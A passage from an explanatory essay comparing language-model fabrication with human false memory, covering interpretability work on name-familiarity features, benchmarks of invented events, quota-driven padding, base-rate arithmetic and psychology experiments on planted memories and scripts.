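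Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature. The non-existent film "20 Angry Men" also activated an unknown-name feature, but the real "12 Angry Men" did not. The same features distinguished known names from unknown ones for all four kinds of name.

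The researchers then changed the features to test whether they affected the answers. They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally declined. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all of them. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce that feature, it declined far fewer. As a comparison, they also strengthened randomly chosen features. They could also make the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player, or invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

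Part of the effect seems to come from how the model retrieves facts. Some of its components normally move information about a person or film from the position of the name to where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these components take less information from the name's position, even when the model had learned the facts.

These experiments show that the features can cause a model to abstain or fabricate, but not that they explain most ordinary fabrications. The researchers had to steer the features strongly, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. They had found the features in the base model, which had no special training in declining questions, so post-training seems to have put an existing signal to a new use.

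Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers ran the model as a plain text predictor and gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". The name was unknown, so any sport would have been a reasonable guess. When they ran the model as an assistant and asked which sport Batkin plays, it declined to answer.

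When Claude acted as an assistant, a group of features that led it to decline questions was active by default. A question about Michael Jordan activated known-name features, which suppressed this default and let Claude answer, but Batkin's name did not activate them. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for the Batkin question, Claude replied that he played chess.

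This can also go wrong without anybody interfering, when a model recognises a name but lacks the information to answer the question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper in his field that he had not written. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. Several known-name features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined that question too.

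The account is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the changes that did make it decline were much larger than the features' normal activity.

Later work suggests that familiarity is a matter of degree. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a newer Google model, Gemma-4-12B, declined questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes. When each of the seven was paired with each of the other 35, the athlete the model declined to discuss had the weaker familiarity signal in more than 95% of pairs. Pushing the signal for well-known athletes towards "unfamiliar" steadily increased refusals. The researchers could also suppress refusals at a later layer without changing the familiarity signal, so the signal and the refusal are separate steps.

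Models also invent answers more often for some kinds of fact than for others. In some relations, a model gets from the subject to the answer by roughly the same simple mathematical step, whatever the subject. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested 15 relations on made-up subjects, for which the right response was always to decline. In all four models tested, the more closely a single step approximated a relation, the more often the model invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. This is probably because the step works just as easily on an unknown subject and yields an answer of the right type. The invented answers for these relations were also more often plausible.

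### Is this like the feeling of knowing?

People often sense that they know an answer before it comes to mind. Psychologists call this the *feeling of knowing*, and it too can be wrong.

In 1992 Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter published experiments in which people practised unfamiliar arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, some of them many times. Each time a problem appeared, people had less than a second to choose between recalling the answer and working it out. Later, some problems combined familiar numbers with a different operation, so nobody could have learned the answers. People still tended to choose recall if they had seen the numbers often, because their first feeling of knowing came from the familiarity of the question rather than from having the answer.

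The following year, Asher Koriat put more weight on what comes to mind during the search. In his experiments, people memorised short strings of letters and later tried to recall them. The more letters they came up with, the surer they were that they would recognise the whole string, even when the letters were wrong.

Claude's answer about Karpathy looks a lot like the arithmetic result. In both cases, a familiar question prompted an attempt to answer even though the answer was missing. The results on relations match Koriat's result less closely. They show that models invent more when an answer is easy to produce, but not that this ease affects anything like a sense of knowing.

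The evidence also differs in kind, because Reder and Ritter changed how often people had seen the numbers, while the researchers who studied Claude and Gemma changed the signal inside the model. A closer test would be to train a model on many sentences about an invented person without giving a birthday, and then ask for it. If the two processes are alike, more sentences should make the model more likely to invent a date.

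People and models differ more clearly in what happens next. A person with a strong feeling of knowing searches for the answer, may fail to find it, and can then say so. In the Claude example, once the known-name features had suppressed the default, the model produced a plausible answer. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have more chance to catch the problem, which may be one reason GPT-5 fabricates less when it reasons, as OpenAI reports in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

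Another difference is that people can report their feeling of knowing, whereas a model's answers can be a poor guide to its internal signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure that it knew a given player, film, city or song, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although its internal features separated these well from known ones. Strengthening the known-name feature moved the answers a little further towards "yes".

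In all of these experiments, researchers give the model a name and ask about it. Volokh mentioned only familiar things in his question, such as law schools and sexual harassment, and left ChatGPT to supply the professors, so no unfamiliar name could have made it decline to answer. Nobody has traced what happened inside ChatGPT when it chose Turley, but a check that depends on unfamiliar names is unlikely to help much when the model picks the names itself.

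## What does a request for rare events do to people and to models?

Three things about Volokh's request made it hard for ChatGPT to answer truthfully. Few real cases fit his description and also come with newspaper quotations. Telling the model to include examples implied that examples existed, just as a *presupposing question* such as "When did X happen?" implies that X happened. He also asked for at least five examples.

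These pressures often occur together, but not always. "Has a bridge ever collapsed in this town?" is about a rare event but doesn't suggest that it happened. "When did the bridge collapse?" presupposes a collapse. "List ten bridges that have collapsed in this county" presupposes collapses and sets a quota.

### When nearly every candidate is false

Suppose someone wants a list of bridge collapses in 1,000 towns over 100 years. That makes 100,000 combinations of town and year, and suppose a bridge really collapsed in 20 of them. A speaker considers every combination and is very good at telling real collapses from false ones, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The speaker then accepts:

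- 90% of the 20 real events, or 18
- 0.1% of the 99,980 others, or about 100

Only about 15% of the events on the resulting list happened, even though the speaker judged 99.9% of the candidates correctly. If 20,000 of the 100,000 candidates had been real, the same speaker would have accepted 18,000 real events and 80 false ones, so more than 99% of the events on the list would have been real.

In general, if *p* is the share of candidates that are real, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

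share of accepted events that are real = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, *f* affects the share of true events much more than *h* does. Recognising all 20 real collapses would raise that share only from 15% to 17%. To make half of the list true, the speaker would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 5,500.

When a language model writes a list, it spreads probability over the things it could write rather than going through 100,000 candidates one by one, and small probabilities on many false events add up. If each real collapse is 900 times as likely to come up as each false one (the ratio of 90% to 0.1%), real collapses still make up only about 15% of the collapses that come up. The ratio may be much higher for a famous disaster and much lower for an event that the training text mentions once.

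The example assumes that the speaker is equally strict however rare the events are, but people who know that almost every candidate is false can demand better evidence before they accept one. The example also treats all false candidates as equally tempting, when some are much more believable than others. The exact percentage therefore means little, but a low false-alarm rate can still produce a mostly false list.

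### Surveys of rare events

In 1997 David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, used the same reasoning to criticise surveys about guns. *Defensive Gun Uses* reports estimates of how often American civilians use a gun to defend themselves, ranging from 108,000 times a year, based on the National Crime Victimization Survey, to 2.5 million, based on smaller telephone surveys.

Harvard School of Public Health's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use* summarises an argument Hemenway takes from epidemiology. If doctors test a whole population for a rare disease, most who test positive may be healthy, because there are so many more healthy people to misdiagnose. Similarly, suppose a survey asks 5,000 adults whether they used a gun in self-defence in the past year, and five of them did. If 1% of the rest wrongly say yes, the survey records about 50 false reports, so the estimate is ten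 times too high even if all five real users say no.

Some people probably hide such incidents, as defenders of the high estimate argued, because the incidents may involve their own illegal behaviour. But in this example, concealment can remove at most five reports, while 4,995 people could add a false one.

The arithmetic shows only that a large overestimate is possible. If only one person in 10,000 made a false report, concealment could easily be the bigger problem. So Hemenway also compared the survey claims with other evidence, and concluded that the claim of many millions of defensive gun uses a year was invalid.

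A false yes in a survey isn't necessarily a false memory. The person may be lying or joking, may have misunderstood the question, or may be describing something that happened in an earlier year. Hemenway's argument holds for any mix of these causes. It therefore helps explain why false answers can make up a large share of the yeses when an event is rare, but it provides little evidence about how often people misremember.

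### A film that did not exist

In October 1992 an El Al Boeing 747 crashed into apartment buildings in Amsterdam. The news covered it heavily, but nobody filmed the crash itself. In *Crashing memories and the problem of 'source monitoring'*, Crombag, Wagenaar and van Koppen (1996) asked Dutch adults about a film of the crash as though one existed. More than 60% said they had seen the crash on television.

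*Crashing Memory 2.0* (Patihis and Loftus, 2016) reports that 55% of people in the first of two studies and 66% in the second said they had seen a film of the crash, though no such film existed, and that about 45% reported details of what it showed. This was probably a source-monitoring error, in which people who had heard about the crash and seen pictures of the aftermath mistook what they had imagined for something they had watched. The crash itself was real, however, so agreeing that they had seen a film of it took much less invention than agreeing to an imaginary crash would have.

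Other researchers got similar results with other events. In studies that Patihis and Loftus review, 44% of people said they had seen film of the car crash that killed Princess Diana, and 55% said they had seen film of a sinking ferry. A 2022 replication, *Suggested false memories of a non-existent film*, found lower rates of 25.7% and 38% in its two studies.

It is tempting to put these errors down to the presupposition, but *'Of course I remember seeing that film'* (2006) suggests that much of the effect has another cause. The researchers asked 120 people about non-existent footage of the assassination of Pim Fortuyn, a Dutch politician, and varied the wording:

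| Wording | Said they had seen it |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 63% |
| Specific, highly suggestive | 30% |
| Specific, less suggestive | 30% |
| Neutral | 27% |

Ambiguous wording clearly contributed more than suggestion to the gap between 63% and 27%, although Patihis and Loftus attribute the gap to suggestion. The question that got 63% asked about "the amateur film of the Fortuyn shooting", which some people could have taken to include film of the aftermath. A specific question that was highly suggestive raised the rate by only three points over the neutral one, or one person out of 30 if the four groups were equal in size. With groups this small, presupposition could still have had a substantial effect.

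Follow-up questions also reduce the number of apparent false memories. In *What's behind crashing memories?*, two-thirds of 88 people said they had seen the Fortuyn footage, but fewer than 10% gave details they could not have seen. When the researchers told them that no such footage existed, most said they had not fully understood the question.

In *Familiarity breeds distortion*, Ost, Granhag and colleagues asked people in Britain and Sweden about security camera footage of a bus exploding in the London bombings of July 2005, or about a computer reconstruction of the explosion, neither of which had ever been shown. They asked three months after the bombings, and tried to separate people who only said yes from those who seemed to be picturing something. Of the 100 British participants they asked, 34 said they had seen the footage or the reconstruction, but only 12 would say whether the bus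 had been moving.

Forty percent of the British participants and 16% of the Swedish ones said they had seen the security camera footage. The British participants had also seen more of the real coverage, which would have given them more material to mistake for the missing footage.

Patihis and Loftus found a similar drop in their study of United 93, the plane that crashed in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001. They told students that footage of the crash existed. On a computer questionnaire, 33% said they had seen it and chose at least one false detail. In a later interview that made clear which crash was meant, 13% described a detailed false memory. A question that presupposes something false can therefore get a false yes from a large minority of people, sometimes a majority, but far fewer seem to remember what they say they saw.

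### Accidents that never happened

*PhantomBench* is the closest equivalent for language models. The researchers split the names of real events in Wikidata, a public database, into common patterns of two or three words, such as "Battle for", and rarer pieces, such as "Wagner". They then recombined these into new names, such as "Battle for Wagner".

The researchers searched for each new name in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarded any that appeared, which removed 28% of the candidates. The remaining 62,411 invented names and terms included names for 680 accidents, 300 natural disasters and 1,168 historical events. A later web search suggested that 4.6% of a sample might exist, but excluding those barely changed the results.

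Some of the invented names are clumsy, such as "Hama Battle of Fort" and "Ava Tropical depression". Two people who rated a sample found the invented names less specific than rare real ones. More natural names may make the test harder, since models made somewhat more errors on plausible-looking names, although the correlation was only about 0.2.

The researchers asked whether each thing existed, what it was, when it happened and where. They counted an error whenever a model treated the thing as real instead of abstaining. Six small open models made errors on 16.2% of the questions about whether something existed and 33.4% of the questions about what it was or meant. The average error rates for accidents, disasters and historical events were similar, at 17–20% and 32–33% respectively.

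The models behind those averages varied widely. Across all four kinds of question, Gemma 3 12B made errors 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3% of the time. The models with the fewest errors also tended to abstain more often when asked about common things that do exist, so some of their advantage came from general caution.

The next table gives error rates for a subset of 1,200 invented names, mostly of events, and includes some newer models:

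| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 32% | 38% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

The most striking case is GPT-OSS, which accepted only 5% of the names when asked whether they existed but gave a location for 80% when asked where they were. So for roughly three-quarters of the names, it gave a location for something whose existence it would not affirm when asked directly. A question that presupposed the names were real often failed to trigger whatever allowed the model to reject them.

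Presupposing that something exists doesn't always lead to more errors. Llama made fewer errors when asked when or where something happened than when asked whether it existed. Presupposition also can't explain the whole difference between 16.2% and 33.4%, because questions about dates presuppose existence too, and the six small models made errors on about 22% of those. A model can work out a plausible meaning from the words in a name, but a date requires something more definite.

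One question was where the "Delta Air train crash" happened. Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and also called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Mistral 7B replied that the crash was not widely known, but then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles International Airport on November 1, 2017. Qwen 3 8B said there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name, then added a false story about a Delta plane grounded in 2017 because a train had derailed near the airport in Atlanta.

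Qwen's answer shows that a model can abstain from answering the question and still fabricate something else. The researchers checked 64 answers counted as abstentions and found false information in 11.

At these error rates, anyone who built a list of rare events by asking a model about every candidate would include many false ones. Qwen 3 8B wrongly accepted 4% of the 1,200 names when asked whether they existed, one of the best results in the test. At that rate, it would accept about 4,000 of the 99,980 false bridge collapses. Web search often helps, because a search for an invented event may find nothing, but it is less useful for real events with little written about them.

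The newest models in the test are Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google designed both for speed, so we can't infer from their results how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Gemini 3.6 Flash had higher error rates than 3.5 Flash, so a new version may not improve on the last.

### Are obscure events like invented ones?

*PhantomBench* presents evidence that models treat invented things and rare real ones alike. The researchers compared how often eight models abstained under each combination of question type and set of names, which gave 64 pairs of rates. The rates for invented things correlated at 0.78 with those for rare real things, but at only 0.31 with those for common things. When models abstained, they also did so in similar ways for invented and rare things, such as saying they were unsure or suggesting a different name.

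Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark mainly about longer conversations. In a separate experiment, they asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, using the same templates for invented items and for real but little-known ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and tended to give wrong answers about the real ones.

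Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item has no consistent trace in the training data, while a little-known real one often has some. Even a faint trace gives a model a real chance of guessing correctly, and training may have rewarded the model for trying. This fits Claude's mistake about Karpathy, whose name it recognised.

Both results can be true, because a correlation doesn't compare levels. Suppose that under three different wordings, a model abstains on 90%, 70% and 50% of questions about invented things, and on 60%, 40% and 20% of questions about rare real things. The correlation is perfect, even though the model abstains much less often on the real things.

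The experiments also differ in what they count as obscure. *PhantomBench* counts a name as rare if it appears at most 15 times in the document collection. A paper with 40 citations could easily appear more often than that, so some of the little-known items in the other experiment may have been more familiar to the models. *PhantomBench* also builds its invented names from pieces of real ones, which may make them seem more familiar than a title made up from nothing.

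The models could also make different errors about real and invented things. Fan and colleagues asked for details such as the year of an artwork or the identification number of a paper. A model can correctly recognise a real paper and still invent its number, but to give a number for an invented paper, it also has to treat the paper as real. *PhantomBench* measures whether models abstain, so it counts a correct answer about a rare real thing the same way as a fabricated answer.

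Invented names therefore seem suitable for testing which wordings and models encourage abstention, but not for estimating how often models fabricate details about obscure real events. That rate could be higher, and it could depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 abstained more when it reasoned before answering, especially on little-known items, while Fan and colleagues saw the opposite trend in DeepSeek's models.

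### Four known cases and a request for ten

A speaker who knows of four real bridge collapses can answer a request for "any you know of" with a short list that is completely true, but a request for ten leaves six places to fill. If the speaker fills them with guesses that each have a 10% chance of being right, the expected number of true events rises from 4 to 4.6, but the expected share of the list that is true falls from 100% to 46%. If only four such collapses ever happened, all six guesses must be false.

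When a speaker is asked for ten rare events and knows only four, guesses to fill the list are less likely to be right than they would be for common events. The speaker can avoid guessing by stopping at four, or by adding cases that don't quite fit and saying so, such as a bridge that closed before it fell. But a test that counts correct items and ignores wrong ones would still favour the list of ten.

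*Padding to k* (2026) tests a quota directly, though in a different task. The models had to extract items from a document in an output format that required a minimum number. When the document contained too few, open-weight models padded their lists. Random variation between answers does not fully explain the padding, because when the researchers sent each model 300 prompts twice, it changed whether it listed too many items in at most 8% of cases.

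The models had the documents in context, so they could have checked that there was nothing more to extract. A model that answers from parametric knowledge has no document to check and might pad more. But an ordinary request for ten examples is a weaker demand than a required format, so a model might be more likely to give fewer than it was asked for.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) comes closer to testing what happens when a model runs out of knowledge. It compared long answers about one part of a person's life with answers that could draw on two parts. The share of true claims was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher for the broader answers. For example, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3% when models could write about a person's career as well as their early life. The researchers concluded that models run out of reliable facts on a narrow topic and start to add speculative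 ones. The effect is small, but it might be larger for rare events, because a model may know only a handful of a particular kind, whereas a person's life contains many facts.

A longer list isn't necessarily a problem if the model has learned enough to fill it. In *ListQA* (2026), models answered questions whose correct answers contained three to eight items. They typically scored only one to three points lower on lists of four or more than on lists of three. But enough true items existed to complete every list, so we can learn little from this about what happens when someone asks for more items than exist.

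Nobody appears to have tested how the number of events requested affects the accuracy of those that models recall from parametric knowledge. Researchers could test this using kinds of event with a small, known number of true cases. They would first count how many a model can name when no number is requested, then ask for three, five or ten. If models fabricate because they run out of facts, accuracy should hold until the request exceeds that first count, and then drop. If the requested number itself encourages guessing, accuracy should start to fall sooner. Giving people the same task would show whether a quota affects them in the same way.

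## Are invented events typical of their kind?

A speaker who knows of four bridge collapses but lists ten has to make up the other six. If people fill such gaps from a schema, as Bartlett thought, their additions should resemble what a place usually contains or how an event usually unfolds.

William Brewer and James Treyens tested this in 1981 by asking people to wait briefly in what looked like a graduate student's office, then taking them elsewhere and asking, without warning, what the office had contained. It had a desk and a chair, as expected, and an unexpected skull, but no books. Of the 30 people who wrote down what they remembered, nine reported books.

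The reports of books are a good example of schema-consistent intrusion, because people knew that offices usually have books and had no other reason to report them. But some of the nine may have reasoned that the office must have had books, rather than remembered seeing them. The same doubt arose about Bartlett's readers.

### Visiting the doctor

People have schemas for events too. In 1977 Roger Schank and Robert Abelson used the word *script* for a person's general knowledge of a routine, such as entering a restaurant, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) began by checking whether people agree about what scripts contain, asking 33 students to list what people generally do at a restaurant. The students mentioned 730 actions in all, counting repeats, and only four were actions that no other student mentioned. Lists like these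 let researchers measure how typical an action is instead of relying on their own impressions.

The researchers then had 18 students read 18 very short stories. In one, John feels ill and decides to see the doctor. He checks in with the receptionist and looks through some magazines, a nurse asks him to undress, the doctor prescribes pills, and he goes home. The story never mentions John arriving at the office or the doctor examining him, though both belong to the script.

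About 20 minutes later, the students wrote down what they remembered. If they had read only one story based on a script, 19% of the actions they wrote down were in the script but not in the story. If they had also read a related story, such as one about Bill visiting the dentist, the figure rose to 31%. With three related stories it was 28%.

The researchers had asked for the exact words where possible but allowed the gist, so some of these intrusions may have been loose paraphrases. A second experiment avoided this problem by showing 45 students individual sentences. The students rated each one from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had):

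| Kind of sentence | One story | Two related stories | Three related stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the story | 5.46 | 5.40 | 5.59 |
| In the script but not the story | 3.91 | 4.62 | 4.81 |
| Other false sentences | 1.71 | 1.76 | 1.86 |

The students could still tell the sentences they had read from the ones the script merely implied, but they found this harder when they had read related stories. Bower and colleagues' explanation is that each related story activates the script's actions again, including those the story leaves out. Activation-monitoring theory explains errors on word lists in much the same way.

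### Why people remember the spilled soup

People can remember interruptions to a routine better than the routine itself, so memory doesn't simply favour the typical. In another experiment, Bower and colleagues inserted interruptions into longer stories. An interruption might be an obstacle, such as a menu in a language the customer can't read, or a distraction, such as a waiter spilling soup on the customer. They also inserted irrelevant remarks, such as the colour of the waitress's hair. When 24 students recalled the stories after about ten minutes, they remembered 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the routine actions and 32% of the irrelevant remarks.

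The real advantage for interruptions may be larger than 15 points, because students could guess routine actions but not interruptions such as the spilled soup. A student who had forgotten that the customer paid could still write that he paid and get credit for remembering it.

In *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities*, Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer (1979) proposed a simple explanation for both results: a person stores a pointer to the script, plus a tag for each action that isn't typical of it. The memory of a story about a restaurant meal might consist of "restaurant, as usual" and "the waiter spilled soup". The person can later fill in ordering and paying from the script, whether or not the story mentioned them, but the script doesn't supply a soup accident that the story never included.

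Bartlett's readers seem to be an exception, because they often replaced odd details with familiar ones, perhaps because they had no suitable script. Spilled soup is easy to recognize as a departure from an ordinary meal, but a reader who doesn't know what usually happens in a story about a war party of ghosts can't easily tell which parts are unusual. So the schema account strongly predicts that the details people add will be typical, but only weakly predicts which true details they will lose.

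### Are plausible events easier to plant?

In these experiments, people added details to their memory of a real room or a story they had read. To study whole events, psychologists try to plant a memory. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* describes a typical study, in which a parent confirms that something never happened to the participant as a child. The researchers then tell the participant that the parent said it did happen, and ask for details over two or three sessions.

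Pezdek, Finger and Hodge (1997), in *Planting False Childhood Memories*, tested whether such suggestions work better for events that fit what the person already knows. They read descriptions of three true events and two false ones to 29 Catholic and 22 Jewish high school students. One false event involved a Catholic ritual and the other a Jewish one. Seven Catholic students and no Jewish students remembered only the Catholic event, while three Jewish students and one Catholic remembered only the Jewish event. Two students remembered both.

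In a second experiment, 20 people read false stories to a younger sibling or other close relative. Three of the relatives remembered getting lost in a shopping mall, but none remembered receiving an enema.

Both results fit the prediction, but the numbers are small, and the comparison on the Jewish event is between three students and one. The results also have more than one possible explanation, because a Catholic student is more likely than a Jewish one to believe that a Catholic ritual could have happened to them, and also knows more about what happens in it.

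Hart and Schooler (2006), in *Increasing Belief in the Experience of an Invasive Procedure That Never Happened*, tested these two explanations separately. They gave 112 students false information that enemas had been common for children, an accurate description of the procedure, both, or neither. Of those who read that enemas had been common, 24% became more confident that they had received one, compared with 8% of the others. The description of the procedure had no such effect.

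They then ran a second experiment with 70 students and asked about memory as well as belief. Neither kind of information made students more likely to report remembering an enema. If anything, students who had read about the procedure reported less memory of it, perhaps because they now knew what such a memory should contain.

A recent experiment had a similar result. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, reports that psychologists told 103 adults that as children they had either lost a toy or, less plausibly, nearly drowned. All of them had earlier said that neither event had happened to them. When the psychologists suggested that the event had happened once, up to 52% came to believe they had lost a toy, but only 10% came to believe they had nearly drowned. When they suggested that it had happened repeatedly, plausibility had no statistically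 significant effect on belief. Before the participants tried to imagine the event, 9% to 16% of each group had a false memory of it, and plausibility made no clear difference.

Plausible events, such as getting lost or losing a toy, are also more likely to have really happened. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* describes Andrews and Brewin's reanalysis of a study that tried to convince people they had been lost in a shopping mall. Half of the participants the original researchers had scored as having full false memories described similar experiences that may really have happened, such as getting lost somewhere else. Plausible events may therefore seem easier to implant partly because researchers counted some true memories as false.

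There is good evidence that expectation shapes false details, and reasonable evidence that it affects which whole events people will believe happened. It is much less clear that plausibility makes people more likely to vividly remember a whole event that never happened.

### What this predicts for models

If models fill gaps as people do, the events they invent should be more typical than real events of the same kind, with the places, people, dates and outcomes that come up most often. Models should also describe unusual real events as more typical than they were. For example, if a ship knocked down a bridge in August, a model might say that a spring flood washed it away.

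Fabricated court cases seem well suited to this question because court records are detailed and mostly public. In 2023 a lawyer in Manhattan faced sanctions for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) is a large study of legal errors by four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Its questions were about real cases, however, so the models invented details of cases rather than whole cases.

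When asked who had written the majority opinion in a US Supreme Court case, the models were wrong about 80% to 88% of the time. They also named a few justices far more often than those justices had written opinions. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, an influential judge of the early nineteenth century, roughly as the schema account would predict. PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, a less expected choice because he is better known for his dissents than for his majority opinions.

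Dahl and colleagues also asked what had happened in a case after the Supreme Court's decision, and GPT-4's answers came closer to following a script. The model tended to reply that the litigation had ended there, which is a natural ending for a story about a lawsuit, but many cases go back to a lower court. The researchers checked these answers only by asking the question twice and looking for contradictions. A model that always gives the same ending rarely contradicts itself, so we can't tell from the results how often that ending was false.

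It can also be hard to decide what counts as typical. Dahl and colleagues mention that ChatGPT once invented a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that established a right to same-sex marriage. Ginsburg was famous for her dissents, so the invention is typical of her career. But she was a liberal justice who voted with the majority in that case, so it is atypical of her position on gay rights. Researchers would need to choose the comparison group before they look at the fabrications, because for almost any invention they could find some group in which it is typical.

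All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The way the errors cluster may have changed less, but researchers would have to measure that again too.

### Meetings that could not have happened

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, tested models on impossible events. They took 400 well-known people, found 1,500 pairs whose lives did not overlap, and asked models to describe the "famous meeting" between, for example, Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. GPT-4 and three of the Llama models never accepted the premise that the pair had met. OLMo 7B did so 66% of the time and Alpaca 7B 87% of the time. Another model judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of human judges in 83% of a sample.

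These are also old models. But the results suggest that models can describe implausible events, at least when the question says they happened. This fits the weak link in *PhantomBench* between plausible-looking names and errors. Pezdek's students were much more selective. However, only a few accepted even the plausible events, and none were asked about anything physically impossible.

Ravichander and colleagues also tried to trace errors back to training data, which they divided into three kinds:

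- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: the training data contained the false claim, or contained something true that the model took out of context.
- Type C: the training data contained neither, and the model made something up.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so a public collection of web pages often had to stand in for it. In a check of 100 invented meetings from each of three models, the two names in a meeting rarely occurred in the same document. The models were therefore probably not repeating a false story from their training data.

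The result was different for computer code. Programs often use packages, which are bundles of code written by other people, and models sometimes call for packages that don't exist. Depending on the model, 38% to 72% of these invented names did appear in the training data or its stand-in, some as the names of files in somebody's own project and others as parts of real packages. An invention can therefore look typical because it is a real thing in the wrong place, rather than because the model has combined the usual features of such things into something new.

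Models also named the wrong colleges for US senators, even though an article with the right answer was often in the training data. This could be misrecollection, which is how Ravichander and colleagues interpret Type A errors. But a model can fail to learn a fact that is in its training data, and then it has nothing to misremember. The errors would fit the schema account if the models mostly named colleges that many other senators attended, but the study did not measure this.

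### Sixteen names in a hundred lists

When a model is asked for examples, it chooses the items, so its answers should show which ones come up most readily. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) gave four models 100 requests, such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", and repeated each request 100 times per model. The 100 answers to a request could have included 1,000 different items. In the median case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave only 16, and Amazon's Nova Pro, the most varied of the four, gave 31.

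Adding "popular" to the request for actors, or a similar word to the other requests, made little difference. Claude gave a median of 16 different items with or without the word, and Gemma 3 4B gave 22 with it and 18 without it. The models seem to treat a request for examples much like a request for well-known examples.

The models could produce other examples. When the researchers put a random word before the request, Gemma's median rose from 18 to 35, although Claude's rose only from 16 to 18.

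The items on these lists were generally real, and some categories, such as Shakespeare's few dozen plays, were too small to allow hundreds of different answers. The results therefore don't show that fabricated events are typical of their kind. They do show how strongly a model can favour a few items when many others would fit, and that tendency would probably persist once the model ran out of true items.

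### Any good guesser is typical

A simpler explanation for all of this is that the speaker always makes the best guess, which doesn't require a memory. Suppose floods cause 60% of bridge collapses in some country. If someone who knows nothing about a particular collapse has to name the cause, their best guess is a flood. A speaker who always guesses this way will blame floods for 100% of the collapses, which makes the invented accidents much more typical than the real ones.

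A speaker could also guess each cause as often as it really occurs, blaming floods 60% of the time, and the invented accidents would then be as typical as the real ones. So how typical a model's fabrications are may depend on how the program picks words from the model's probabilities. Dahl and colleagues generally used a setting that always picks the most probable next word, which alone could explain why a few justices dominated the answers. Agrawal and Goyal used a setting that allows less probable words and still got narrow lists. They attribute this to training on next-word prediction, which puts most of the probability on a small set of common words.

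The prediction about unusual events has the same problem. A speaker who blames every collapse on a flood will be wrong only when the cause was something else. All of the speaker's errors will therefore describe unusual collapses as typical ones, even though the speaker knows nothing about any of the collapses.

This objection applies to people as well, since the nine people who reported books in an office without books could have been guessing. But guessing alone doesn't explain other evidence about people, such as their better memory for interruptions. We should expect models to make typical errors whether or not anything like human memory is involved.

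### Telling memory from guesswork

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure how a model guesses and check whether guessing accounts for its errors. They could write reports of several hundred invented bridge collapses, most of them caused by floods, and train a model on the reports. Each report would give the cause as a flood or a ship collision, or leave it out. The researchers would then ask the model for the cause of each collapse.

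The reports without a cause reveal the guessing rate, *g*, which is how often the model says "flood" when it has nothing else to go on. Suppose the model has retained the stated cause with probability *r*, and otherwise guesses. Then it should say "flood" this often:

- if the report said flood: *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*
- if the report said ship: (1 − *r*)*g*

With a guessing rate of 80% and a retention rate of 50%, the model would output "flood" for 90% of the floods and 40% of the ships. If the model either retains the cause or guesses it, and retains both kinds of cause equally well, the two groups of reports should give the same value of *r*.

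Suppose the model gives "flood" as the cause of 90% of the events caused by floods but only 24% of those caused by ships. It must have retained 70% of the ship cases and 50% of the flood cases, so it retains unusual details better, as people did with interruptions. If it gives "flood" for 60% of the ship cases, it has retained only 25% of them. It would then be replacing unusual causes with the typical one more often than equal forgetting and guessing can explain, as people did with the canoes in Bartlett's experiment.

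Researchers could give people a smaller set of the same reports and compare the results. Even a close match would not prove that people and models share a mechanism. Training changes a model's weights more when the model gave the actual next word a low probability, so a model might retain unusual details better for a reason unrelated to scripts or tags.

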